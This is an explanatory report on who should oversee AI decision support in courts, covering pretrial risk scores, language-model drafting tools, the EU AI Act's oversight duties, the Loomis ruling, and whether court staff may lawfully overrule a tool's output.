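# Who should oversee AI decision support in courts, and can court staff do it reliably?

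## What do courts use AI for, and what is there to oversee?

AI decision support is software whose output informs a decision that a judge still makes. The output may be a score for how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, a summary of a long file, or a draft order. Courts mostly guard against mistakes by putting a human in the loop, a person who reviews each output and may accept, change or reject it. Several people in and around a court could do this, and they differ in what they can see, how much time they have and what they have authority to change.

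In 2017, San Francisco police arrested a 19-year-old for gun possession while he was on felony probation. Staff at a nonprofit, the Pretrial Diversion Project, scored him on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. A staff member miscounted the days he had already spent in jail. The judge received what the nonprofit's chief executive later called an incorrect score, followed the recommendation that came with it, and released him to a program of regular check-ins. Five days later a photographer, Edward French, died in a robbery. Prosecutors charged the released man and a companion, who both pleaded not guilty. KPBS reported in *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) that the judge also had, at least in theory, the defendant's criminal record. So two people could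 have caught the mistake before the release, and neither did. A correct score might not have kept the man in jail, since the tool's output is only advice.

### How a risk score is built

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, developed the PSA and provides it for free. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide and many counties use it elsewhere, for hundreds of thousands of assessments a year, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which trains and supports the tool's users. The PSA uses nine facts about a person's age, criminal record, current charge and past court attendance to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

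The organization's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each factor, so anyone can check the sum. A 20-year-old might be arrested on a nonviolent charge with no other charge pending, no missed court dates, and one earlier felony conviction that brought a jail sentence. Toward the new-arrest score, he gets 2 points for being 22 or younger, 1 for the felony conviction and 2 for the earlier sentence to incarceration. The total is 5, which converts to a 4 on the six-step scale. If the person who reads his record overlooks the jail sentence, the total drops to 3 points and the scaled score to 3, which looks as plausible as the correct score. The failure-to-appear score stays at 2 and the violence flag stays off, because incarceration counts only toward the new-arrest score.

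Each jurisdiction writes a release conditions matrix, a table that pairs combinations of PSA scores with levels of supervision. The recommendation for release or detention comes from this matrix, not from the PSA itself. Software such as the *PSA Scoring App* computes the scores, applies the local matrix and prepares the report for the judge. An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. A judge who overrides a recommendation based on the PSA departs from local policy as much as from a statistical estimate.

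*Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2025), also from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, includes two ground rules that bear directly on checking the tool's results. Staff may not calculate scores by hand, to avoid human error, and every report must list the person's results on all nine factors beside the three scores. Automation prevents arithmetic errors but not the misreading of a criminal record, which was the San Francisco mistake. A judge or defense lawyer can, however, compare the listed factors with the record.

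The PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions to set its weights. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. It finds that most risk tools in use worldwide add up points in this simple way and that few use machine learning. A systematic review it cites found moderate predictive power in six pretrial tools, including the PSA, with AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. At 0.70, given one released person who is later rearrested and one who is not, a tool scores the first higher about seven times in ten.

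A score can therefore mislead a judge even when the officer has entered every fact correctly, because the weights may fit the local population badly or something outside the nine factors may matter more in a particular case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo, which a judge can notice but the tool cannot take into account. They add that judges also respond to demeanor and to their own fatigue, so the extra information can improve or worsen their decisions.

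### Tools that research, summarize and draft

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, generate text in answer to a request. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes how three American judges use them. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, starts preparing for a hearing by giving the filings to a tool that produces a timeline, which would otherwise take his law clerks, the lawyers who research and draft for him, 30 minutes to an hour. He may also ask it for questions to put to the attorneys or for weak points in the plaintiff's argument. Samantha Jessner, of the Los Angeles County Superior Court, asks a tool called Learned Hand for the controlling authorities on a point of California law. Both judges and a chief judge in Florida also use AI to help draft rulings, and all three say they reach their decision before drafting begins.

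The best-known failure of these tools is hallucination: invented content, such as a nonexistent case, presented as fact. Products built for lawyers draw their answers from databases of real cases, which reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford University study that found mistakes in 17 to 33 percent of queries to the legal research tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then.

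The distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission, which Williams (2026) applies to legal AI in *From Process to Evidence*, is more useful for anyone who has to check a draft. Errors of commission are present in the text, such as a fabricated citation, a misquoted source, or a misstated holding, and a careful reader with a legal database can find them. Errors of omission leave no trace in the text, and Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argues that a reviewer can find them only by redoing the work. In Rodriguez's own example, a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify any statements that appear discriminatory. If it lists six and misses a seventh, the list still looks complete, and someone would have to read the depositions to find the missing statement, which is the labor the tool was meant to save.

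A second officer can recompute a PSA risk score from the same criminal record in minutes and should get the same answer, but a summary or draft order has no formula that a court employee could rerun to check it.

### Who handles an output, and the four tasks

Several people handle a risk score or an AI-written draft. A court administrator or technology office selects the product and signs the contract. With a risk tool, a pretrial or probation officer (in San Francisco, the nonprofit's staff) reads the criminal record and enters the facts. With a language-model tool, the user is often a law clerk, who passes a memo or draft to the judge. The judge makes the decision and may also have typed the request, particularly in courts where judges have no team of clerks. The lawyers for the parties see the result last. Wu recounts that two federal judges issued filings with invented citations and quotations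 in 2025, and that attorneys in the cases alerted them.

Overseeing these tools involves four tasks. Adoption means deciding whether a court should use a tool, and for what. Output review means checking a single output in a single case before anyone relies on it. System oversight means monitoring how a tool performs over many cases, with the power to restrict or withdraw it. Answering for failures means explaining an error to the people it affected and bearing the consequences. Statutes such as the EU AI Act divide such duties among different bodies, and there are practical reasons to do so.

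Adopting an AI tool requires technical knowledge of the tool and knowledge of the task it will be used for, and one office seldom has both. In New York, a technology division of the court system approves AI tools for all judges and court employees. According to Williams, its approval means that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. A judge could say what the task demands but has no figures on how often the tool fails at it, and Williams finds that New York's rules repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has produced. The Los Angeles court has been more cautious, running a one-year pilot of Learned Hand limited to certain civil motions, which gives it a chance to gather evidence before committing to the tool.

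Reviewing an output takes time and access to the source material. The officer who scores a PSA has the criminal record open and knows how to read it, so a second officer could well have caught the miscounted jail days. Neither officer could tell from one file that the points for age were set too high. The law clerk is the obvious person to check citations, but a clerk who used the tool to save time has little reason to spend that time checking for omissions. The judge has the most authority but usually the least time to check. Any of them may accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), or follow it only where it fits what they already believe (selective adherence).

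Williams points out that output review can be measured by counting, for a given tool and task, how often a reviewer accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The second rate matters more here, because a reviewer who accepts everything will accept all the correct output but catch no errors. A rule that only requires someone to look at each output therefore does little to ensure that errors are caught.

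Overseeing the system requires someone who can analyze results across many cases. A judge sees only his or her own cases, and when the judge detains a person, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises jurisdictions to test the PSA on local data before they use it, or after one year of use if they cannot, and to repeat the test every few years. It also advises them to have a mixed team review results at least every three to six months. Practice can fall well short of this advice. San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials' (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) notes that the nonprofit carried out 8,134 PSAs in 2025, and that the sheriff's staff checked 22 of them and found them 98 percent accurate. The court, which was ending its partnership with the nonprofit and had an interest in the argument, objected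 that a sample this small has a margin of error of 20 to 21 percent. That figure is the worst case for a sample of 22, but the objection is sound, because even 22 flawless assessments would be compatible with an error in about one of every eight. It is also unclear what the 98 percent measures, since 21 correct assessments out of 22 would be 95 percent; the staff may have counted individual answers.

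The power to withdraw is of little use without a substitute. In May 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) announced that it would move PSA scoring and pretrial supervision to the county's Adult Probation Department. By late September the nonprofit had stopped taking new clients and its replacement was not ready, as Solinsky Duryea (2026) reported in *S.F.’s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn’t ready*.

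Nobody in San Francisco had decided in advance who would be responsible for a failure. After the 2017 killing, French's sister held the judge responsible, a bail bondsman blamed the tool, the nonprofit's chief executive promised to retrain her staff, and the court declined to comment. Appeals courts hold the judge who signs an order responsible. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that a California appellate court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted. Holding judges responsible is fairer if they can question the people who prepared the material. The San Francisco court complained that the nonprofit's chief executive signed every progress report on released defendants, so judges could not question the staff who knew the defendants.

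### How much courts use these tools

The best figures on language-model tools come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American federal judges. In December 2025, the researchers sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 judges, drawn in proportion to the four types of judge covered, and 112 (22.3 percent) responded. Just under 62 percent of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4 percent used one daily or weekly. The most common purpose was legal research, at 30 percent. Only two judges (1.8 percent) used AI to draft documents that they file in cases.

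Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) quotes Linna as saying that the study is, to the authors' knowledge, the first to ask a random sample of federal judges such questions. Random sampling is a strength, but the results are still uncertain. The 62 percent figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points from chance alone, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, or more reluctant to admit using it. Only six appeals judges replied. In a later question, 51 percent said they do not use AI in their work, including fifteen who had just reported using a listed tool. AI use in state courts is even harder to estimate. Saxena reports a response rate of 10 to 12 percent for a survey of 135 San Diego County judges.

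Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) lists 157 AI projects in 43 courts in its *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). It counts projects, while the American survey counts people, so the two can't be used to compare how much each country's judges use AI. System oversight has to start with a list of tools like this one.

In the American federal courts, individual judges largely set their own rules on AI. Of the judges who answered a survey, a third allow their staff to use it, a fifth formally prohibit it, and about a quarter have no official policy. Nearly 40 percent said that others in their chambers use AI for legal research. Jaitley and colleagues think this figure is more likely too low than too high, because judges may not know what their staff do. Some respondents wrote that they could not say whether their staff used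 AI at all, so they may be reviewing AI output that they believe a law clerk wrote.

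## Whom does the law make responsible for oversight?

Rules in Europe and the United States require a person to oversee the AI tools that courts use in making decisions. American rules mostly make the judge responsible. The European Union's AI Act makes the body that uses the tool responsible and lets it choose who does the oversight, so a court could assign a judge, a law clerk or a technician.

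### Which court tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act applies directly in every EU member state. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, those in categories that lawmakers consider especially dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. The duties fall on providers, which develop a system, and on deployers, which use one under their own authority. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, which marks the changes lawmakers made in July 2026. A court that buys a drafting tool is a deployer. A court system that builds its own tool and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider and takes on the design duties. Individuals can be deployers too, except in personal, non-professional use, so a judge who opens her own chatbot account to work on a case might be a deployer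 in her own right, though one could argue that she uses it under her court's authority.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers systems that others use on the authority's behalf. Kiejnich-Kruk (2026), in *The AI Act*, an article in a Polish law journal, concludes that the category includes tools meant for registrars, assistants and judicial trainees who support adjudication.

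The exception for ancillary administrative tasks appears in Recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Its examples include anonymizing judgments and communication between staff. The recital also allows AI to support judges' decision-making power but not replace it, because the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity." Recitals help interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. This one also concerns who decides a case, and a person can check a tool's output without deciding the case.

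The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* explains which common court tools fall under point 8(a) of Annex III. Systems that draft judgments are high-risk, even if they only produce drafts in small claims. Systems that read the facts of a case, pick out precedents and suggest how they apply are also high-risk. Annex III joins research and application with an "and," but the Commission considers either one sufficient for a system to qualify. Transcription software, website chatbots and software that assigns cases by workload fall outside point 8(a).

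Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some tools that would otherwise count as high-risk, because they only perform a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work for an assessment, or improve work a person has already finished. The Commission's examples include sorting incoming claims by type, proofreading a judgment, and comparing a judge's finished draft with the file to find factual points the draft does not address. If a claim-sorting tool also recommends whether a claim is admissible, it loses the exemption and the high-risk duties apply, even if court staff review the recommendation afterwards.

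A judge can use AI both for tasks that the Act treats as high-risk and for tasks that it does not. The Texas judge Xavier Rodriguez, who is outside EU law, has a tool build timelines from the filings and sometimes asks it for weak points in the plaintiff's argument. The Commission places a chronology of events documented in the evidence outside point 8(a), provided the system does not evaluate the material. Finding weak points requires evaluation, so it would probably fall under point 8(a). The Commission assesses a product that combines such functions as one system, so the whole product might well be high-risk. A tool that only builds timelines would carry no oversight duty under the Act, although a timeline that leaves out an important event can mislead a judge.

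Risk scores are harder to classify. Point 6(d) of Annex III covers tools that law enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess the risk that a person will offend or reoffend. The Act counts public bodies responsible for carrying out criminal penalties as such authorities, which could include a probation service. A score prepared for a judge might instead fall under point 8(a), as a tool that helps the judge interpret the facts. The simplest scores may not come from AI at all, since the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output. Software that adds up Public Safety Assessment points from a published table follows a fixed rule, and its user could argue that it infers nothing. Most risk tools work in roughly this way, so if that argument succeeded, the Act would not cover many of them.

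Kiejnich-Kruk warns that deployers may be tempted to classify a system as lower-risk than it is because their duties are so extensive, and she considers this danger particularly acute in the judiciary.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 deals with the design of high-risk systems. Providers must build them so that "natural persons," the legal term for human beings as opposed to organizations, can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

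- (a) **Understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation**, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. With a legal research tool, this would mean knowing roughly how often it misses a controlling case and noticing if it starts to miss more.
- (b) **Remain aware of automation bias**, particularly with systems that supply information or recommendations for a decision that a person makes. All AI decision support fits that description.
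- (c) **Interpret the output correctly.** A judge who reads a 4 on a six-step risk scale as a four-in-six chance of rearrest has misunderstood it.
- (d) **Decide in any particular situation not to use the system**, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) **Intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely** with a stop button or something similar.

Few people in a court could do everything Article 14 lists. Interpreting and overriding an output are parts of output review, and they suit someone who has the case file open. Monitoring performance is system oversight, which requires results from many cases. A clerk can close the tool on her own screen, but only the technology office has the administrator rights to halt it for the whole court. Article 14 refers to overseers in the plural, and it does not prevent a court from dividing the five items among several people. Dividing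 them seems the most workable reading, although the text does not require it.

The Act sets a minimum number of people for oversight in one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in policing, migration and border control. The Act does not require this double check for a draft judgment.

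Article 14 also mostly concerns whether people are able to oversee the system. The provider has to make it possible for them to notice an anomaly or resist automation bias, but nobody has to measure whether they do. A provider could plausibly comply with item (b) by putting a warning on the screen. The word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph might support a stricter reading, under which oversight that catches few errors would not comply, but the article contains no figure or test that a regulator could apply.

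### Whom a court must appoint, and by when

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to support them in that work. The European Commission's copy, *Article 26*, predates the July 2026 amendments, but the requirement is unchanged in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

The article does not define these four requirements, so a court has to work out what they mean for each tool. Someone checking a draft order needs to know enough law to recognize a misstated holding. Someone checking a risk score needs to be able to read a criminal record and probably needs to know some statistics as well. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, relaxed a separate duty that covers all staff who work with AI. Employers previously had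 to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures that support the development of that understanding. People assigned to oversee a high-risk system still need whatever training the task requires.

Authority presumably means that the overseer's rejection of an output takes effect. A judge's authority is rarely in doubt, while that of court staff depends on national law about who may exercise judicial power. Support could include time, access to the underlying documents, and protection from a superior who wants the work done faster. A law clerk with an excellent legal education and ten minutes per draft is competent but arguably lacks support.

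Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies whether the overseer is a judge or a member of staff. This makes sense in a law that applies the same wording to banks, hospitals and employers, and Article 26(3) expressly lets deployers organize their own resources for oversight. Each court therefore has to decide for itself. It could appoint the judge in each case, who would have the necessary authority but be harder to support, or a specialist, who would probably be easier to support but have less authority.

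Kiejnich-Kruk does not settle the choice either, but the job she describes would better suit a specialist. She reads Article 26 as calling for a person who controls how the system operates, rather than one whose corrections to its results are a permanent part of its learning process. She suggests regular audits, automatic alerts when results depart far from the average, and rotation of supervisors, because people who monitor automated systems for long periods grow tired and begin to assume that the system can't fail. This advice is sensible for overseeing the system, but it does not cover item (d) of Article 14, the power to reject an output in a particular situation, which someone has to exercise in each case.

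Other duties in Article 26 fall on the court as an institution. It must monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The court can do this only if someone there notices the problem, and a court that assigns oversight only to individual judges may not have given anyone that job. Judicial independence limits how far an outside regulator may supervise a court.

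Under Article 27, a court, like other public bodies, must also assess a high-risk system's likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and notify the regulator of the results. The assessment must cover how the court will implement human oversight and what it will do if a risk materializes, including its complaint procedures. This may be the first time a court puts in writing who checks what. But Kiejnich-Kruk cites findings by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that such assessments are often informal and concentrate on privacy and data protection. None of the law enforcement staff in the agency's research mentioned the presumption of innocence.

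No court has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under that regulation, these duties apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Assuming that courts count as public authorities here, a court that installed a drafting tool in November 2027 and left its design unchanged would have more than two and a half years before it had to appoint an overseer.

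### *Loomis* and the judge's discretion

The United States has no general statute that assigns responsibility for this oversight. Its best-known ruling on AI decision support, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), leaves oversight to the sentencing judge.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and attempting to flee an officer. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, while Loomis said he drove it only afterwards. The judge who sentenced him to six years had a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. Judges often receive such scores in a presentence investigation report, which, according to the Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis* (2017), typically gives a sentencing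 court background on the offender. Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process.

The court ruled against him without dissent, holding that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing within certain limits. A score may not determine whether a defendant goes to prison or for how long. It may be one factor in diverting a prison-bound offender to an alternative, in assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and in setting the terms of probation. The officials who present the score must attach warnings. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, summarizes them: the tool is proprietary, nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and some studies raise questions about whether it disproportionately classifies Black offenders as higher risk.

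*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by COMPAS's vendor, equivant, explains that the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had said that other, independent factors supported the scores. The court therefore concluded that COMPAS had not determined whether Loomis could be supervised safely. In her concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that a trial judge who considers such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

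Under this arrangement, staff pass on the score with the warnings, and the judge is expected to use discretion in weighing the score for each defendant. The judge has little information for doing this. COMPAS is proprietary, so a judge can't recompute its score, whereas anyone can recompute a Public Safety Assessment score. A judge warned that the tool may rate Black defendants too high still doesn't know by how much, or whether it has done so in this case.

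*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court cases on two controversial kinds of American risk tool, including criminal justice risk assessments. Green found that these documents rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and he concludes that most research suggests people cannot perform it reliably. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm by giving governments a false sense of security when they adopt a flawed tool and by letting vendors and agencies blame its operators for errors.

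The objection to *Loomis* is that the court identified serious faults in COMPAS but still allowed its use, relying on a safeguard that nobody had shown to correct them. Telling judges that a tool has not been validated locally, for example, does not fix that problem. Green would require agencies to justify a tool publicly, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

One defense of the ruling is that the Wisconsin justices were deciding whether one defendant had received due process, which does not guarantee an accurate prediction. Judges had long relied on their own impressions of how dangerous a defendant was. Green himself cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and consistently than public servants. If COMPAS does too, a judge who follows it without correcting anything may still be better informed than one who has no score. But this argument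 supports using the tool without showing that the safeguard works, and even the tool's accuracy in Wisconsin was uncertain because it had not been validated there.

The ruling's limits on how judges may use the score are a stronger defense, because they don't depend on the judge spotting an error. If a score can't lengthen a sentence, a wrong score can do only limited damage. These limits are hard to enforce, though. A judge may use the score to decide whether a defendant can live safely in the community under supervision, but not to decide whether the defendant goes to prison, and for many defendants those two questions are nearly the same. A judge swayed by the score can also list other reasons that point the same way, such as a long criminal record, and an appeals court would struggle to tell from the transcript whether the score had influenced the decision. Abrahamson's demand for reasoning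 on the record would help somewhat, since it would at least show how the judge assessed the tool.

Green found the documents for his survey through searches and news coverage, so they illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is. He was writing before the AI Act was final and before courts used language models to draft. Even so, his central point is hard to answer on the law alone, because *Loomis* rests on a factual claim about how judges behave, which only data on their decisions can confirm or refute.

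### What court policies now require

Language-model tools have prompted courts to write internal policies, which are more specific than *Loomis* about who does what. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which provides central services to the federal judiciary, issued interim guidance on July 31, 2025. According to a letter that October from its director, Robert Conrad, to Senator Chuck Grassley, the guidance permits the use of AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. Under the guidance, users should independently verify everything the tools produce, and both the users and the people who approve the use are accountable for the resulting work. The guidance also encourages individual courts to set their own policies.

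Whoever approves the use of an AI tool is accountable for it. If a federal judge lets a law clerk use one for research, the clerk has to verify the result, and the judge is still responsible for it. This rule works less well when nobody has approved the tool, which may happen in the chambers of the many federal judges who have no official policy on AI.

New York State has gone further by naming an office. Its court system adopted an interim AI policy in 2025 that binds every judge and court employee. As Williams describes it, the Division of Technology and Court Research approves AI tools, but only for technological safety. The policy deems general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research, whether they run on a public or a private model, because they may fabricate citations and analysis. Because this rule restricts the system itself, it protects litigants even if every reviewer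 is careless, provided that people obey it. The policy treats translation and transcription tools as less sensitive.

In New York, the person who uses an AI tool is responsible for verifying its output. The court system's advisory committee on AI recommends that judges independently validate AI output before they rely on it, and says that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. AI training is mandatory for the entire workforce, a broader requirement than the AI Act's, which concerns the people assigned to oversight. The training may also be shallower, since a course for everyone can't cover the weaknesses of one drafting tool in depth. The committee would struggle to produce the error rates that Williams finds missing, because its judges, administrators, lawyers and academics serve only as their regular duties allow.

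An Italian statute divides responsibility for AI in courts between judges and the executive. Under Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, only a *magistrato* (a judge or prosecutor) may make decisions on the interpretation and application of the law, the assessment of facts and evidence, and the adoption of rulings. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI for organizing court services, simplifying judicial work and ancillary administrative tasks. Until the AI Act applies in full, the ministry also authorizes any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting the national AI authorities. The article does not assign anyone to check a tool's output, so a law clerk could do it as long as the judge decides.

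The table shows whom each set of rules makes responsible for the four oversight tasks. "Open" means the rules assign the task to no one in particular.

| Rules | Adoption | Output review | System oversight | Answering for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | The deployer, normally the court, after a rights assessment | People the deployer assigns; judge or staff left open | The deployer, which must monitor and if necessary suspend use; also the provider and the regulator | The deployer and the provider, toward the regulator |
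| *Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Open | The sentencing judge | Open | The sentencing judge, through reasons on the record and on appeal |
| US federal interim guidance | Individual courts and whoever approves the use | The user | Open, subject to local policy | The user and whoever approved the use |
| New York interim policy and committee recommendations | Division of Technology and Court Research | The user; for judges, as a recommendation | The Division controls access to tools; measuring errors is open | The judge, who may not delegate judgment |
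| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Ministry of Justice, until the AI Act applies in full | Open | Ministry of Justice for the rules on administrative uses; otherwise open | The judge, for the decision |

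## May court staff lawfully overrule a tool?

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have authority, which creates a dilemma when the overseer is a law clerk or a technician. If the overseer can keep a faulty output from the judge, they change what the judge knows, and perhaps how the case ends, so they may be exercising judicial power without being a judge. If they can only comment, the judge can ignore the comment, and they have no real authority.

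### Withholding a score or attaching a note

Suppose a Public Safety Assessment report leaves out a defendant's earlier jail sentence and therefore gives a new-arrest score of 3 instead of 4. A clerk notices the error and takes the report out of the file, and the judge holds the hearing without it.

The clerk's action can reasonably be defended because the score was wrong, software has no right to a hearing, and the judge can still read the criminal record, as judges did before the tool existed. Clerks also leave things out of every memo they write. But the judge and the lawyers don't know that there was a report, so nobody could have corrected the clerk if she had misread the record. The defense might have cited the score of 3, and the prosecutor would have wanted the corrected score of 4.

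Some errors are also less clear than a missed jail sentence. If the defendant was earlier sentenced to a locked treatment center, and the scoring rules leave it unclear whether that counts as incarceration, the clerk has to interpret the rules. If she then removed the report, she would settle a disputed point about the defendant without hearing either side.

Now suppose that the clerk may only attach a note saying that the report seems to omit a jail sentence. The note is useful because a judge could check this in a minute. But a judge with a full calendar may read the 3, skip the note and release the defendant, and the clerk can do nothing more. If the note stays inside the judge's chambers, the prosecutor can't raise the issue either. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should be able to disregard or reverse an output, and a clerk who may only attach a note can do neither.

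### What the law reserves for judges

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when a court determines someone's civil rights or a criminal charge. In *The Role of Judicial Assistants* (2019), the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe, concluded that judges' legal assistants are not part of the tribunal. It also said that judges can't delegate their decisions at will, because judicial independence exists to protect the people who come to court, not as a privilege for judges. The opinion does not bind courts, but it draws on replies from member states about how their assistants work.

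How much a judicial assistant may do depends on how close the task comes to the decision. The CCJE treats legal research and cross-checking references as outside the decision-making process. Assistants may sift large files under a judge's guidance, but only the judge may establish and evaluate the facts. Many countries let assistants draft judgments, although the CCJE warns that a complete draft, or a memo proposing an outcome, can steer the judge's thinking. In some countries, assistants decide minor matters themselves, such as the costs of proceedings. The CCJE requires a legal basis and close supervision for this. By these standards, a clerk may compare a risk score with the record, but removing the report comes closer to evaluating the facts, and she has no legal basis for it.

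The Convention is more flexible about pretrial detention, where courts often use risk scores. Under Article 5(3), the authorities must bring a detained suspect promptly before "a judge or other officer authorised by law to exercise judicial power." Someone other than a judge may therefore order a release, but only if the law authorizes it.

American rules reach a similar result through the judge's own duties. A canon of judicial ethics reproduced by the California Judges Association requires judges to hear and decide every matter assigned to them unless they are disqualified. It does not mention staff, but a judge who lets a clerk decide a matter has arguably not met that requirement. Under the Code of Conduct for United States Judges, which covers federal judges, a judge also should not direct staff to do anything on the judge's behalf that the code would forbid the judge to do. So if a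 judge may not drop a report from the file without telling the parties, the judge may not have a clerk do it either.

Supervision also requires the judge to know what the clerk has done. Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna (2024), in *AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings*, argue that judges who can't check a tool's output against its input end up solely accountable for a system they don't control. A clerk who filtered the output without telling the judge would make this worse, because the judge would also be accountable for the clerk's choices.

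### Magistrate judges

Legal systems nevertheless let people who are not full judges decide many things. American federal courts appoint magistrate judges to share the work of district judges, who run the federal trial courts. Section 636 of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* lets magistrate judges order a defendant's release or detention before trial, and lets district judges assign them most other pretrial matters. The district judge may reconsider an order in those assigned matters if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

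Motions that could end a case, such as summary judgment motions, and motions to suppress evidence in a criminal case get a stricter review. The magistrate judge may hold hearings but only proposes findings and recommends a result. The parties receive a copy and have fourteen days to object. The district judge must then decide the disputed parts *de novo*, or afresh. A committee note in Justia's *Rule 72* explains that the magistrate judge's findings have no special protection in this review. The district judge can accept, reject or change the recommendation, hear more evidence, or send the matter back. In civil cases, a magistrate judge can also hold the whole trial and enter judgment, but only if the parties consent, and the court must tell them they may refuse.

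This arrangement is weak because the fresh review depends on an objection. Alexi, a legal research company, quotes *Roberts v. Beard*, a 2019 federal ruling that a district court need not review afresh the parts of a recommendation to which neither party objects. In criminal cases, a party who fails to object waives the right to review, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC Appendix Rule 59*. The parties can therefore object only if they know what the magistrate judge did. They receive the recommendation in writing, but nobody receives anything when a clerk removes a risk score.

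Magistrate judges are also an imperfect precedent for court staff, because they are judicial officers. Full-time magistrate judges serve eight-year terms, and the court can remove them during a term only for cause, a protection that law clerks lack.

### The Rechtspfleger

The German *Rechtspfleger*, a court officer with their own decision-making powers, is a closer comparison because the office grew out of a staff job. The federal government's bill *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechtspflegergesetzes* (1998) describes how lawmakers, over several decades, transferred whole areas of work from judges to these former assistants and improved their training. By 1998 the Rechtspfleger was the competent court for most enforcement of judgments and for large parts of non-contentious jurisdiction, such as land registration.

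The current *§ 9 RPflG* (Lexmea) makes the Rechtspfleger independent in substance and bound only by the law. Under *§ 10 RPflG* (Lexmea), the rules that disqualify a judge with a conflict of interest also apply to the Rechtspfleger, and a judge rules on any challenge to a Rechtspfleger.

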